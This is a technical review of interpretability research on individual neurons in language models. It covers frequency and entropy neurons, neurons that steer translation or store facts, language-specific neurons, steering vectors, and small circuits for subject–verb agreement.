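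The same study identified token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency $f$. If a neuron adds $c \log f$ to every logit, it multiplies each token's probability, before normalization, by $f^{\,c}$. With $c = 0.1$, if one token is 1,000 times as common as another, the ratio of its probability to the other's roughly doubles. These neurons move the prediction towards or away from word frequencies, which are a sensible fallback when the context gives little guidance. Their top tokens would probably look like a meaningless list of common words.

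Lower confidence reduces the loss when the model is wrong. In the example above, doubling $s$ raises the loss by 0.27 if the first token is correct but lowers it by 0.73 if the third is. When a text repeats an earlier passage, models tend to copy the continuation. Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons make these predictions less certain, and they describe this as hedging against confident mistakes.

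### Neurons that switch attention heads off

Some neurons act on attention. An attention head, one of several units in an attention layer, divides its attention among the current and earlier tokens in shares that add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. Instead, heads often put nearly all their attention on the token that marks the start of the text. In GPT2-medium's median head, what is copied from that token is 19.4 times smaller than what is copied from other tokens on average. A head that gives the start token 90% of its attention has only 10% left for the tokens that matter.

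Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that cause this. A head compares a query, computed from the current position, with a key $k$ from each earlier one. Writing $W_Q$ for the matrix that computes the query, they scored each neuron by

$$h = w_{\text{out}}^\top W_Q^\top k_{\text{start}}$$

If $h$ is positive, an active neuron increases the head's attention to the start token. In a test of the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4, deleting its contribution from the input of a single head in layer 5 made that head pay less attention to the start token and increased its output, so the neuron had been reducing the head's output. Like $W_U w_{\text{out}}$, the score is calculated from weights, but it requires guessing which later component reads the neuron.

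### Early layers, and neurons that are never active

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) examined OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either exactly zero or active. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons were never active on a large and varied collection of text. One could still multiply a dead neuron's output weights by the unembedding and perhaps name the neuron from the result, although it added nothing to the output on that text.

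Many of the other early neurons detect a single token or a short sequence of tokens. Larger models have more specialised detectors, especially for longer sequences, and each layer mostly detects tokens and sequences that earlier layers don't. These neurons promote likely next tokens and also lower the score of the token that activated them. That makes sense because the residual stream starts as a vector for the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one.

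Other neurons depend on position. The study counted a neuron as positional if the mutual information between its being active and its position in a 2,048-token text exceeded 0.05. Mutual information here measures how much the position reveals about whether the neuron is active. The search began with neurons active only at the first few positions, but the threshold can exclude them. A neuron that is active at all of the first ten positions and no others depends entirely on position, yet its mutual information is only about 0.03 (0.045 if measured in bits) because it is so rarely active. The method therefore probably undercounts such neurons.

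Gurnee and colleagues used the same procedure on GPT-2 and found position neurons mainly in its first three layers. A vector that encodes position doesn't correspond to a natural list of next tokens, so these neurons' activations are much more informative than their output weights.

### Reading outputs through the later layers

Multiplying an early neuron's vector by the unembedding assumes that it reaches the end of the network unchanged. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a newer method that allows for the layers in between. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. It measures how the final stream vector $x_{\text{final}}$ responds to a small change in the stream at layer $\ell$, and averages this over many positions in many texts:

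$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final}}}{\partial x_\ell}\right], \qquad \text{readout} = W_U\, J_\ell\, w_{\text{out}}$$

If later layers didn't change the vector, $J_\ell$ would have no effect and the readout would equal the simpler one. Suppose instead that the later layers in the earlier example swap the first two coordinates. The neuron's vector (0.4, 0, 0.2) then arrives as (0, 0.4, 0.2), and its highest score is for "red" (0.6) rather than "tea" (0.2).

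The J-lens is an average, so it can hide differences between contexts. If later layers turn a vector towards one token in half of all texts and away from it in the other half, the J-lens shows nothing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, point out that some positions also give very noisy measurements. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits a separate matrix to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can still hide differences between contexts.

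Shone and Dunlap used J-lens readouts to revisit three objections to studying single neurons: that one neuron responds to unrelated things, that representations change from layer to layer, and that recalling a fact involves many neurons. They tested their readings by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers.

Their figure that about 1% or fewer of neurons add two unrelated concepts at once comes from these readouts. A neuron's output vector also kept roughly the same meaning when moved across most layers, though it should have become meaningless if each layer had its own code. One explanation in the 2020 key-value study was that values in lower layers fail to match the next word because those layers use a different space. This result makes that explanation less likely. Early neurons may instead do something else, such as clearing away the current token.

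Recalling facts depended on many neurons, as the third objection says, but the model recalled them along several readable paths. Any single neuron would therefore explain only part of how the model recalls a fact.

### One output for unrelated inputs

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the output both when a prompt asks about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when a prompt asks who wrote the Gospel of John. By the usual standard, the neuron looks polysemantic because it is active on two unrelated topics. The automatic description that Choi and colleagues generated from its activations doesn't mention the name "John".

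The sign of the activation also matters. In Llama's gated MLPs, an activation stays near zero unless the gate is open. Shone and Dunlap found that this neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron effectively adds $-w_{\text{out}}$. Reading the top tokens of $w_{\text{out}}$ itself would give the opposite of the neuron's role.

There was already a hint of this in the Wikipedia model, which both key-value studies used, so their results can be compared. Annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns in the passages that activated a neuron, but only 1.5 in the tokens its value promotes. Both studies required a pattern to appear in about the same share of examples (3 of 25 passages and 4 of 30 tokens). However, there are more possible patterns to find in a passage than in a single token, and Geva and colleagues thought their annotators had missed some, so the true gap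 may be smaller.

Whether this answers the polysemanticity objection depends on what one wants to use the neuron for. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines polysemanticity by what activates a neuron, and by that definition the John neuron is still polysemantic. Its activation doesn't reveal whether the text is about passwords or the Bible, so it would make a poor detector of either. But researchers can still use it to explain why the model output "John", even though unrelated inputs activate it.

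Part of the output's consistency is also guaranteed in advance, because an MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, however varied its inputs are. It can't add one vector for passwords and an unrelated one for Gospels. Shone and Dunlap had to find out whether the neuron's vector can be interpreted as one concept, and the random vectors in the 2022 study show that not every vector can.

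The answer also depends on what counts as a concept. The hacker's tool and the evangelist have little in common except the name John, so a token readout can't distinguish them. English reuses names and words so often that counting tokens will sometimes make two roles look like one. A token readout could also miss a second role that no token expresses, such as changing the model's confidence or suppressing an attention head. The 1% figure is good evidence that neurons rarely promote two unrelated groups of words at once, but it doesn't show that 99% of them have a single role.

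Still, the example shows how easy it is, when looking only at top passages, to call inputs unrelated without checking what the neuron does in response. The Titanic neuron that Cammarata describes, which has stray activations before "boat", is a similar case. Tigges and colleagues avoid this mistake by including a neuron's effects when they define its modes. The early Pythia neuron that responds to "prime factors" and "International Coven" would be harder to explain by its effects, because the two phrases have no obvious next word in common.

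### Why translation and BERT studies rarely read outputs

The translation and BERT researchers had little evidence of this kind, mainly because of the units they studied. A hidden-state dimension in a translation encoder affects the translated words only through the attention mechanism and the whole decoder, which involve several nonlinear steps, so it has no fixed list of words that it makes more likely. Bau and colleagues therefore had to erase neurons or change their values and see what happened to the translation.

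In BERT, each hidden-state dimension has a fixed direction, its own axis. But later layers mix that axis with all the others, and the output stage applies another nonlinear layer before scoring words. Because the axes are at most weakly privileged, the tokens that score highest along them might be no more coherent than those for a random direction. The researchers were also mostly studying properties of the input, such as whether a word is plural, and labelled text is the natural tool for that.

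This calculation was possible in some of the models studied. In an LSTM language model like those Dalvi and colleagues studied, the top layer normally feeds directly into the output matrix, so each of its dimensions has a fixed list of scores for the next word. Dalvi and colleagues instead ranked these dimensions by their weights in a part-of-speech classifier. BERT's MLP neurons also add fixed vectors to the residual stream, as in GPT-2, but most BERT studies probed the layer outputs.

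## Changing neuron activations to change what a model says

Bau and colleagues changed the activations of neurons in a translation encoder to control the tense, number and gender of the translations. They were motivated partly by gender bias in machine translation. Google Translate had translated a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify gender as "he is a doctor" and a similar one as "she is a nurse".

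### Controlling tense, number and gender

Their procedure for an English–Spanish model had five steps:

1. Tag the words of a set of English sentences and their Spanish translations for a property such as tense.
2. Work out which Spanish word translates which English word, using an alignment program trained on two million sentences.
3. For each neuron in the encoder, measure how well its activation on the English word predicts the property of the Spanish word.
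4. At each word to be changed, set the best $k$ neurons to a new value and let the decoder translate.
5. Tag and align the new translation. The attempt succeeds if the English word now lines up with a Spanish word that has the desired property.

The third step matters for gender. Most English nouns have no grammatical gender, so gender neurons are easiest to find through the Spanish words. The new value is

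$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

where $\mu_1$ is the neuron's average activation on words with the current property, $\mu_2$ its average on words with the desired one, and $\beta$ a number the researchers vary. With these definitions, $\beta$ has to be negative to move the neuron towards its target. If a neuron averages −0.2 on past-tense verbs and 0.3 on present-tense ones, $\beta = -1$ sets it to 0.3 and $\beta = -3$ sets it to 1.3.

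| Change | Neurons changed | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

The detailed counts for tense are more favourable than the success rates, because the model kept the original tense in only 7% to 8% of cases in either direction. Of 1,225 past-tense verbs, 820 came out in the present, 85 stayed in the past and 311 aligned with no tensed word. Of 3,235 present-tense verbs, 1,586 came out in the past, 256 stayed in the present and 1,363 had no tense. Most of the gap between the two success rates, 67% and 49%, comes from words that lost their tense. Bau and colleagues count these as partial successes, but some may be garbled translations, or English verbs that the model would have translated as nouns anyway. The same counts for unmodified translations would separate these cases.

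At the best success rate, the changes lower the BLEU score by about 2 points. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because BLEU compares the output with a human translation in the original tense, so even a perfect change of tense lowers the score.

In one example, the researchers changed a neuron's activation on the word "parties" in "The interested parties". This neuron tracks grammatical number, and its activation is normally negative on plural nouns and positive on singular ones.

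| Activation | Translation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25, −0.125 or 0 | Las partes interesadas | Plural |
| 0.125 | La parte interesada | Singular |
| 0.25 | Cuestion interesada | Singular |
| 0.5 or 1 | Gran útil | Singular, but nonsense |

At 0.125, the article, noun and adjective all became singular. The researchers had changed the activation on only one English word, so the decoder made the rest of the phrase agree. They acknowledge that they picked their examples.

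### Activations outside the normal range

Each coordinate of an LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1. The value used in the number example is within this range, but several values used in the tense examples are not. To change the translation of "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" to the present tense, Bau and colleagues set a neuron to 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. They suggest that Chinese needed such a large value because it does not usually mark tense. But French does mark tense and still needed −20, while −1 was enough for Russian.

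At −50, the neuron's signal is at least 50 times as strong as any the decoder received from it in training. A connection that normally makes almost no difference could then determine the tense. The Spanish version of this sentence is better evidence, because setting the neuron to 0 was enough to turn "apoyó" (supported) into "apoya" (supports). Setting a neuron to 0 erases its signal, so in this sentence its ordinary activation was helping to keep the verb in the past tense.

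### Is gender more distributed than tense?

Bau and colleagues conjecture that number and gender were harder to control because more neurons encode them. Antverg and Belinkov's later results from the last layer of multilingual BERT fit this idea. With the Probeless ranking, Spanish gender and number needed two to three times as many neurons as English tense. But that comparison mixes two languages, and multilingual BERT is a different kind of network from the translation models Bau and colleagues studied.

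In the translation model, changing more than five gender neurons did not improve the success rate. This suggests that the spread of gender over many neurons is not the only problem. However, the method chooses neurons that predict gender well individually, so it could miss those that do so only in combination.

The low success rate in changing gender may also reflect a shortage of suitable Spanish words. A Spanish verb has both past and present forms, but most nouns have only one gender, so the model often has to find a different noun. When the researchers pushed "The interested parties" towards the masculine, "partes" became "partidos", which usually means political parties. Repeating the test on nouns with two forms, such as "doctor" and "doctora", would help to check this explanation, and those are also the nouns that matter for gender bias.

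This explanation doesn't work for number, since most nouns have singular and plural forms. But information about number may also remain at neighbouring words. In "these parties", the encoder's state at "these" can still indicate a plural, and the decoder can access it through attention. Number would then be encoded redundantly across words rather than across neurons.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, extended this kind of control from grammar to facts. They looked for MLP neurons in BERT that help it complete sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Let $P(w)$ be the probability of the correct answer when one neuron has activation $w$ and everything else in the network starts as usual, and let $\bar w$ be the neuron's actual activation. Its attribution score is

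$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\gamma = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

The integral raises the neuron's activation gradually from zero to its actual value and adds up the resulting changes in probability. The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. When only one neuron is changed at a time, its score is how much the probability falls when it is switched off. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

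"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons that scored at least 20% as high as the top neuron for a prompt. To remove neurons that respond to the wording, it then dropped those that appeared for too few of the differently worded prompts for the same fact. It first required a neuron to appear for 70% of the prompts, then adjusted this threshold for each relation until facts had two to five neurons on average. The overall average was 4.13, but the procedure was set to produce a number in that range, so the average doesn't show that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

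Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. For neurons chosen by how active they were, setting them to zero lowered the probability by 1.5%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.3%. The gap is large, but the first method chose neurons for their effect on the answer, which is also what the test measured. Also, a relative drop of 29% takes a probability from 60% to about 43%, so the correct answer may well remain the most likely one.

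Two facts of the same kind, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared 0.09. Some "knowledge neurons" are therefore probably tied to a relation, or a type of answer, rather than to one fact. The neurons for Dublin were most active on a sentence that called it "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and much less active on one that called it an iconic destination, but a neuron that responds to any mention of capitals could show the same pattern.

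Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by editing the vector $v_i$ that each neuron adds to the residual stream:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - t + 8\,t'$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are the embeddings of the old and new answers. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, while editing the same number of random neurons never had this effect. This shows that a few neurons can be enough to insert an answer, but not that they stored the old one, because the edit pushes the model strongly towards the new answer whenever the neuron is active, whatever the neuron did before. Random neurons are a weak comparison because many of them are barely active on the prompt. A better comparison would be neurons that are as active as the edited ones but have low attribution scores.

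In a further test, they set the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero to erase a whole relation. For places of birth, perplexity on the erased relation rose from 1,450 to 2,996, while perplexity on other relations rose by only 1.1%. The effect was selective, but a perplexity of 1,450 means the model could hardly predict these facts even before the erasure. It predicted citizenship much better, with an initial perplexity of 28, but erasing that relation raised its perplexity by only 37%.

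### Do the edits change knowledge?

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, one neuron in layer 10 had high attribution scores for both "this" and "that", and another in layer 9 for both "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons shifted the probabilities of number-related words but had only a limited effect on which word BERT chose.

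The search therefore finds a few neurons for grammatical agreement as readily as for Ireland's capital, which makes the word "knowledge" hard to justify. However, part of this similarity comes from the procedure, because the grammar search adjusts its threshold until it has two to five neurons. Niu and colleagues propose an additional measure that needs no threshold and compares the whole pattern of attribution scores across prompts.

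Niu and colleagues also propose two tests for an edited fact. In the symmetry test, a model edited to name Rome as Canada's capital should also name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. In the synonym test, a model that links dentists with toothaches should also link them with tooth pain. Models edited with ROME, a method that changes MLP weights, failed both tests. They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which influence the words a model produces but do not amount to knowledge.

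The symmetry test is a fair objection to describing an edit as a change in what the model knows, but it's weaker evidence about where the original fact is stored. A model might learn to recall Ottawa from Canada separately from recalling Canada from Ottawa, and an edit could change only the first. Failing the test would then mean that the fact has several parts, and the edited neurons could still be one of them.

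This would also reconcile the knowledge neurons result with Shone and Dunlap's later finding that you usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, because lowering an answer's probability by 29% is much easier than making the model give a different answer.

### Neurons for particular languages

Researchers have also used interventions to look for neurons that serve one language. A common way to choose candidates is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), a measure introduced by Tang and colleagues. If $p_k$ is how often a neuron is active on text in language $k$, its entropy is

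$$H = -\sum_k \tilde p_k \log \tilde p_k, \qquad \tilde p_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

A neuron that is active on 30% of French tokens, 1% of German tokens and 1% of Spanish tokens has an entropy of about 0.28. One that is equally active on all three languages has an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three languages. Low entropy therefore marks a neuron as specific to a language. But the measure is based only on how often the neuron is active, so it doesn't show how that activity affects the output.

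In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) tested LAPE on programming languages in Llama-3.1-8B. They set each language's neurons to zero and gave the model three attempts to write a program for each problem. The table gives the relative change in the share of problems solved.

| Neurons removed | Number | Change in that language | Largest change in another language |
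|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,549 | −3.6% | +6.1% (JavaScript) |
| Java | 1,693 | +4.3% | +21.2% (JavaScript) |
| Python | 2,752 | −7.7% | −36.4% (JavaScript) |
| Go | 1,260 | −2.6% | +18.2% (JavaScript) |
| JavaScript | 1,994 | +15.2% | −10.7% (Python) |

Removing the model's "JavaScript neurons" made it better at JavaScript, while removing its "Python neurons" made it much worse at JavaScript. If the labels were right, the first column of changes would show large losses and the second would be near zero. Removing 14,304 neurons classed as language-agnostic, about 1% of the total, left the model unable to solve any problem in any language.

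Yin and colleagues suggest that programming languages share too much for LAPE, an entropy measure, to work. Many of them begin loops with "for" or "while", and their variable names and operators overlap. LAPE may work better on human languages, which generally share fewer words. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that mattered almost only for French text, though they used a probe rather than LAPE to find it.

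For code, Yin and colleagues replaced LAPE with a score that multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss, so a neuron scores high only if it is active and influences the prediction. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its score there is at least 1.5 times its score in any other. Removing these neurons harmed mainly the intended language. As with the knowledge neurons, selecting neurons by their influence makes some effect likely. This test is more demanding, though, because the model has to write working programs and the researchers also removed equal numbers of random neurons for comparison.

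With the new score, Python has 4,656 neurons and Go has only 315. Yin and colleagues attribute the gap to stronger activations on Python, which give more neurons high scores. A language's neuron count is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of the model serves it.

### Neurons compared with trained steering methods

Researchers usually learn steering vectors from examples, such as polite and rude replies, and add them to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. Shone and Dunlap tested whether the output vectors of MLP neurons steer a model as well as learned vectors do. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, without additional training or labelled examples.

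The neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did, but they were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. The "John" neuron in Llama suggests why. It activates on two unrelated topics, so it is a poor detector, but it adds the same vector in both cases, and steering depends only on that vector. A large model also has many neurons to choose from, and the search needs to find only a few with the right effect.

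Adding a neuron's vector directly skips the mechanism that normally determines when the neuron is active. A successful result shows that later layers respond to the vector as intended, but not that the neuron is active in the situations where the model normally behaves that way.

Vectors learned from examples have a further problem. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a vector's effect on the output cannot reveal which direction the model itself uses. For a small change $v$ in the activations, the change in the logits is approximately $Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives. Many directions $v_\perp$ have no effect to this approximation, so

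$$J(v + v_\perp) = Jv + Jv_\perp = Jv$$

If only the first of two coordinates affects the output, the vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) steer a model equally well, and testing the output cannot show which one matches the model's own representation. In experiments on five traits and two families of models, adding vectors at right angles to a steering vector did not detectably change its effect on behaviour.

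Working with a single neuron avoids part of this problem because the model's weights fix the neuron's output vector, so researchers don't have to infer it from behaviour. They still have to check whether the model uses that neuron for the behaviour in question, since neurons with quite different vectors could produce the same change.

The effect of an intervention also depends on its strength. Hewitt used a single vector at four strengths to steer a model towards four tasks, and recommends expecting a network to respond to any intervention in complex ways. For example, a neuron that changes the tense at −50 may do something else at −0.5.

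### From control to a neuron's normal role

Suppose a decoder chooses the present tense when the sum of several signals is positive. One neuron normally contributes between −0.1 and 0.1, and the others together contribute −2 for a past-tense verb. Setting the neuron's contribution to 5 raises the total to 3 and changes the tense every time. Yet its normal contribution is at most a twentieth the size of the others' total, so removing it would not change the tense. An experimenter who saw only the successful control could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model normally relies on this neuron to choose tense.

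Successful steering shows that the neuron can affect the behaviour and that the rest of the network can turn the change into fluent output, as when the Spanish article and adjective became singular along with the noun. Steering is better evidence of the neuron's normal role when the new activation is one the neuron takes on real text of the desired kind. If the neuron normally contributes to the behaviour, removing it should also weaken the behaviour on ordinary inputs, unless other neurons can take over.

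The sentiment neuron meets the first condition better than most of the tense examples, since Radford and colleagues fixed its value at 1 or −1, the limits of its range. The evidence is most complete for the entropy neurons in GPT-2, because researchers both raised an activation and measured what such neurons do on ordinary text.

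## Removing groups of neurons to find circuits

Other neurons may carry the same information as the one removed, so researchers have also removed neurons in groups, looking for a small group that accounts for a behaviour. Subject–verb agreement is the best behaviour for comparing their results because both communities studied it. In "The key to the cabinets is", the verb must agree with "key", not the nearer noun "cabinets". A model passes if it gives "is" a higher probability than "are".

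### Number units in an LSTM

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, took an LSTM language model with two hidden layers of 650 units each and set each unit to zero in turn. Two units stood out. Removing unit 776 affected only sentences with plural subjects, and accuracy on those like "the boys near the car greet" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, about what guessing would give. Removing unit 988 affected only sentences with singular subjects, and accuracy on those like "the boy near the cars greets" fell from 87.2% to 54.2%.

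When the verb directly followed the subject, no single unit made much difference. Ten other units also encoded number, but they switched to the number of the most recent noun. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten did. The network therefore encoded number in a few units over long distances and across more units over short distances.

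Lakretz and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. Unit 1150 stays active from the subject until the verb. Its connections to the two number units push their forget gates open and their input gates shut, so the plural number of "cars" can't overwrite the singular number of "boy".

*Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) used an algorithm that learns which units to overwrite and with what values. In 25 runs on the agreement task, the algorithm chose unit 776 every time and unit 988 in 44% of runs. It also always chose units 79 and 498, which Lakretz and colleagues had missed when testing units one at a time.

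### Borrowing a value from another sentence

Some language researchers who studied transformers replaced activations with realistic values instead of zero. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, gave a neuron the activation it would have had if the subject's number were different. Let $y$ be the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one, and let $y_z$ be the same ratio after changing only neuron $z$. The neuron's natural indirect effect is

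$$\mathrm{NIE}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_z}{y} - 1\right]$$

Suppose that after "The doctor near the cars", a model gives "observe" a probability of 2% and "observes" 10%, so the ratio between them is $y = 0.2$. Setting one neuron to the value it has for "The doctors near the cars" raises the ratio to 0.25. The neuron's effect is the relative increase, $0.25/0.2 - 1 = 0.25$. Changing the input to "The doctors near the cars" raises the ratio to 6, so the total effect is $6/0.2 - 1 = 29$.

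The neurons here are hidden-state dimensions of GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, effects kept growing towards the last layers when the verb directly followed the subject. If even one word came between them, effects peaked in the upper-middle layers and fell to zero by the end. Finlayson and colleagues infer that these models have two agreement mechanisms, as the LSTM did. They tested neurons only one at a time and suggested testing groups next.

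Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, took that step. They ranked neurons by their individual effects and swapped more and more of them at once, until they had swapped them all. For English sentences with the verb directly after the subject, these are the shares of neurons they needed:

| Model | To match the total effect | To reach the largest effect |
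|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-2 | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| XGLM | 4.5% | 16.5% |

Mueller and colleagues explain that a group can have a larger effect than the whole network because many other neurons weakly favour the wrong form, so swapping those too reduces the effect. In multilingual BERT, the total effect was close to zero while the largest effect was about 340. They conclude that a model's answers can understate how sensitive its neurons are to grammar. But swapping only some neurons also puts the network in a mixed state that no sentence produces, and a few prompts with extreme values can dominate an average of ratios. The threshold behind BERT's 1.0% is also easy to reach, because BERT's total effect is often about a hundred times smaller than GPT-2's.

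In their results for multilingual BERT, the 30 neurons with the largest effects on agreement were rarely the same in two languages, whereas in the probing results Spanish and French shared most of the neurons that best predicted number. Neurons that encode number may therefore be more widely shared across languages than the neurons a model relies on to choose a verb. This is only a possibility, because the two comparisons used different tasks and different numbers of neurons.

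In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) extended the question to 67 grammatical phenomena and seven language models. For each phenomenon, they picked the 1% of hidden-state dimensions whose activations differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Setting these to zero lowered accuracy by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for randomly chosen dimensions. The effect varied widely between models, from an average drop of 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma. Subject–verb agreement shared more dimensions with other kinds of agreement, such as that between "these" and "books", than with unrelated phenomena.

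### Agreement circuits made of MLP neurons

Circuits researchers began studying subject-verb agreement through their work on sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) built circuits from autoencoder features and tested them on agreement. On the same task, *RelP* (2025) found that about 100 features accounted for most of Pythia-70M's behaviour, whereas explaining half of it took roughly 1,500 neurons. Results like this made neurons look like a poor unit for building circuits.

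Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to treat the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as neurons. This output, the vector the layer adds to the residual stream, has no privileged basis, unlike the activations inside the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The rest of the improvement came from a better way of choosing neurons. Testing every neuron separately would be too slow, so researchers estimate effects from gradients, which show how the output responds to a tiny change in an activation. A gradient can mislead because a larger change may have a quite different effect. Integrated gradients, the method behind the knowledge-neuron scores, reduce this problem but need one pass backwards through the network for each of several steps. The method that Arora and colleagues use, also called RelP, needs only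 one pass. It treats the attention weights, the normalisation and part of the MLP's nonlinearity as constants fixed at their values for the current sentence, which makes most of the network linear. The score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $v(x)$ is the neuron's activation on the sentence, $v(x')$ is its activation on the same sentence with the subject's number changed, and $m$ is the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. The derivative comes from the simplified network, but all the tests use the real one.

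To test a circuit $C$, they set every MLP neuron outside it to its average over the dataset. If $m(C)$ is the resulting logit difference, $m(M)$ the intact model's, and $m(\varnothing)$ the difference with every neuron at its average, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Completeness uses the same formula but averages the neurons inside the circuit instead. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, meaning that it can perform the task on its own and that nothing outside it can.

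About 100 neurons were enough to control agreement, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures, matching circuits built from autoencoder features. The neurons also tend to have roles that fit the task. In sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have", neurons in the middle layers track whether the subject is plural, and neurons in the last layers track the grammatical number of the upcoming verb. One of them, neuron 4140 in layer 17, responds to plural nouns in several languages.

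The circuit is small partly because the test removes only MLP neurons and leaves all the attention heads working. The test also replaces the removed neurons' activations with averages over similar sentences, which preserves whatever a neuron contributes to every sentence of this kind. The 200 neurons therefore account for the choice between singular and plural, but the model needs many more to predict a verb at all. Circuits of autoencoder features have the same advantages, so the comparison is still fair.

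*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an even smaller agreement circuit in Pythia-1B, with 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject strengthen the number signal, the head carries it to the position just before the verb, and eight neurons there turn it into a prediction. Some of those eight oppose the correct form, which fits what Mueller and colleagues inferred from their group experiments. The study traces only one route, and other parts of the model carry number too.

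### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions. These 23 fell into six groups: the word "capital", the word "state", Dallas, Texas, saying a capital, and saying "Austin".

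They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Changing these activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". With the Texas group suppressed, the model named the capital of a different state, as expected if these neurons supply the middle step. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron from the "saying a capital" group could make the model answer with the state.

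These results support the labels on the groups, but they don't show that the 23 neurons are the whole mechanism. A person chose these neurons from 257, partly because their descriptions made sense, and the researchers chose the factor for each group. Negative factors may also give some neurons activations they never have on real text.

### Searching ten million prompts for groups

All these studies started with a behaviour that a person had chosen. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead started by looking for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together in Llama-3.1-8B, then asked what each group does. They call these groups communities.

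They started with ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. At the last token of each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron by its activation $h$ times the gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction $\hat y$:

$$a = \left| h\, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right|$$

Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, then counted how often each pair of neurons appeared together. Raw counts would favour neurons that are often important. If two neurons each appear in 1% of ten million prompts, they will share about 1,000 prompts by chance. So the researchers linked two neurons only if they appeared together far more often than their separate frequencies would predict. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the resulting network into communities of up to 128 neurons. The researchers set aside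 17 "always on" neurons, most of which matter on a large share of prompts.

To check the scoring method, they used 28 neurons in layer 18 that an earlier study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), had linked to addition. That study found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to work out which month comes six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The model reuses this mechanism for numbers, hours and weekdays. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in the layer included 61% to 93% of the relevant addition neurons, depending on the task.

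### Necessary and sufficient neurons

Shilov and colleagues tested each community on ten million further prompts, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much an intervention changes the prediction. If $p$ holds the original next-token probabilities and $q$ the new ones, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\, \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

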